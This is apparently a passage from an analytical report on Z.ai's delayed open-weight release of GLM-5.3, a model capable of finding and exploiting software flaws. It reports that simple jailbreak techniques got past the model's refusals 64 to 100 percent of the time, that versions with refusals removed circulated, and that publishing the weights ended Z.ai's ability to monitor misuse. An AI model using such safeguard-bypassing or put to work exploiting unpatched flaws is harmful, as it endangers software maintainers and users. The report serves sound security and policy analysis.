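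In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison reflects what an attacker faces with each model, but it is a slightly unfair measure of refusal training, because Anthropic can put classifiers around a hosted model, while a downloaded model has only the safeguards trained into its weights.

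A skilled attacker could have removed even perfect refusals by fine-tuning the model. Because the refusals are weak, unskilled attackers can get past them without fine-tuning. If a technique works 64% of the time and each attempt is independent, three attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one success.

Le Fil IA reported that unrestricted versions of the model were already circulating by the end of September. Hugging Face's record for the model also lists an app called "glm5.3-xliberated-free", a name that suggests somebody had removed the model's refusals.

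While GLM-5.3 was only hosted, Z.ai could watch for misuse, ban accounts and restrict the most sensitive functions to verified users. Once Z.ai published the weights, anyone could avoid these controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws.

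Z.ai couldn't recall the weights either. By 2 September, the main model had been downloaded 94,403 times and Flash 441,348 times, according to noze. A later Hugging Face record for *GLM-5.3* lists 442,064 downloads of the main model. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, so the number of users is unknown. The platform didn't require anyone to apply for access. It now lists 37 compressed versions of the model, which need less memory to run.

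### What two weeks could achieve

Z.ai said it would use the delay to limit the model's potential for attack as far as possible while keeping its value for defence. Two weeks is enough time to run a set of evaluations, add some refusal training and warn software maintainers about the most serious flaws, but not to separate attack from defence, which require much the same skills. Z.ai could no longer filter the training data, the most durable protection known, because it had already trained the base model.

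There is little sign that the delay made the model less capable of attacks. Z.ai reported a CyberGym score of 84.5% at launch, and the model card published with the weights gives the same score. But Z.ai may not have repeated the test after strengthening the safeguards, in which case the card can't show whether the stronger safeguards had any effect.

The delay could also have given people time to fix the flaws that GLM-5.3 had found. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes a public ledger that listed 2,436 findings as of 18 August, 56% of them submitted by one security firm. The details of only 53 were public. The other 2,383 were under embargo, meaning the finders had kept the details private while maintainers worked on the flaws.

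Ten days before the weights came out, about 98% of the findings were still under embargo. From 28 August, an attacker could run the same model on the same software and look for the same flaws. Embargoes are normal and responsible, and some of those flaws may already have had fixes. The findings may also include false alarms. In the research behind CyberGym, people checked 759 crashes and confirmed only nine new vulnerabilities.

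Maintainers would have needed far longer than two weeks. By 2 November, after months of reporting such flaws, Anthropic had told maintainers of 680 open-source projects about 5,087 vulnerabilities found with its models, and it knew of patches for only 629, or about 12%. That share should rise, since many of the reports may be recent, and it may leave out fixes that maintainers made without telling Anthropic.

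A longer delay would have helped more, but not indefinitely. In Commey's calculations, defenders are much more likely to be ready in time with a head start of three months than with two weeks. A three-month delay would have ended in mid-November, the same month Moonshot published the weights of the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro. Commey assumes that only defenders have the model during the delay, but Z.ai had been selling access to GLM-5.3 since the first day.

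### The licence and the business case

Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, a standard licence that lets people do almost anything with the files. For GLM-5.3 it added one condition, which the newsletter Interconnects AI quotes in full. The condition applies to companies that run a "Model as a Service" business and, with their affiliates, have more than $10 billion in revenue over any 12 months. These companies "must pass Z.AI's security review" before using the model for any commercial purpose.

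Li Zixuan, who heads Z.ai's international brand, described the rule more narrowly. According to IT之家, he said a company of that size needed the review only if it planned to offer GLM-5.3 to outside customers. Under the licence text, a large cloud company would also need the review before using the model commercially in its own operations. Users should follow the text, because it is binding. It leaves the scope and method of the review to Z.ai, which must set them reasonably.

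The clause exempts products that build the model into specific features, and companies that only pass requests to a model hosted by someone else. Its revenue threshold is 500 times the one in Kimi K3's licence for hosting companies, so it affects only a few very large companies. Those companies are among the best able to monitor their customers, while a small host with no monitoring needs no review. The clause also doesn't cover Flash, which Z.ai published under the plain MIT licence even though Flash built the Chrome attack. The clause may give Z.ai some leverage over large cloud companies, but it does very little to prevent misuse.

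The licence does not list forbidden uses. Tse and colleagues cite official Chinese guidance that open-weight developers should specify such uses, though a list would mostly affect people who already obey the law.

Delaying the weights probably cost Z.ai little. It was selling subscriptions throughout, and for those two weeks anyone who wanted the model had to get it through Z.ai or one of its partners. Its shares fell 3.6% on the day of the launch, but by late June they had risen more than 2,000% since the company's listing in January, so one day's fall is weak evidence of the delay's effect. A much longer delay could have been expensive, because Z.ai could expect rivals to overtake GLM-5.3 soon. The model had tied with Kimi K3 for first place among open-weight models on a general index from Artificial Analysis.

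### The case for and against the release

The case for publishing the weights starts with the models that were already available. Moonshot had published Kimi K3 a month earlier, and closed models were still better than GLM-5.3 at exploiting flaws. A July commentary in Lawfare called keeping such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argued that governments should focus on strengthening their defences. The later release of Kimi K3.1 Pro supports that argument, since withholding GLM-5.3 would have kept comparable weights from the public for only about two to three months.

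Defenders benefit too. The ledger shows that the model can find many flaws, and Fasano and colleagues accept that its abilities can help people secure their systems. Security teams can also run it on their own machines, as Hugging Face's team did with GLM-5.2 in July. Z.ai deserves some credit for warning people about the model and delaying the release of its weights at all, when several other open-weight developers had published no policy on dangerous capabilities.

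But Kimi K3 was a weaker substitute for GLM-5.3 than their equal general scores suggest. It solved 70 ExploitGym tasks within the six-hour limit, while GLM-5.3 solved 130. Hosted models were better still, but their safeguards made them harder to misuse. For an attacker who wanted a model that would comply and that nobody could monitor, GLM-5.3 was a large improvement. It was released while most of the flaws it had found were probably still unfixed, and simple techniques defeated its safeguards.

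GLM-5.3 seems unlikely to have qualified for the green zone in the framework that Z.ai later co-wrote. The green zone requires the risk to be broadly acceptable even from modified versions, and Z.ai's model card reports no test of such versions. The yellow zone fits the evidence better. It allows staged release, but the stages should depend on what the developer learns, and Z.ai had promised to release the weights within two weeks when its review was still incomplete.

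The timing of the release is therefore much harder to defend than the decision to publish the weights at all. Z.ai could have kept GLM-5.3 on its own servers until maintainers had fixed the most serious flaws in its ledger. This is close to Thinking Machines Lab's proposal to tie wider access to the state of outside defences. Meanwhile, Z.ai could have let outside teams modify the model on those servers. CAISI and Anthropic published their findings within about a month of the weights' release, so a delay of six or seven weeks instead of two might have given Z.ai similar results while it could still act on them.

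How people have used the weights since the release is much harder to establish. Someone running GLM-5.3 privately leaves no records with Z.ai, so an attack or a successful defence may never become public. Britain's cyber agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, just after the release, but attackers had other models to choose from, including Kimi K3. Attributing the rise to GLM-5.3 would require evidence from individual attacks.
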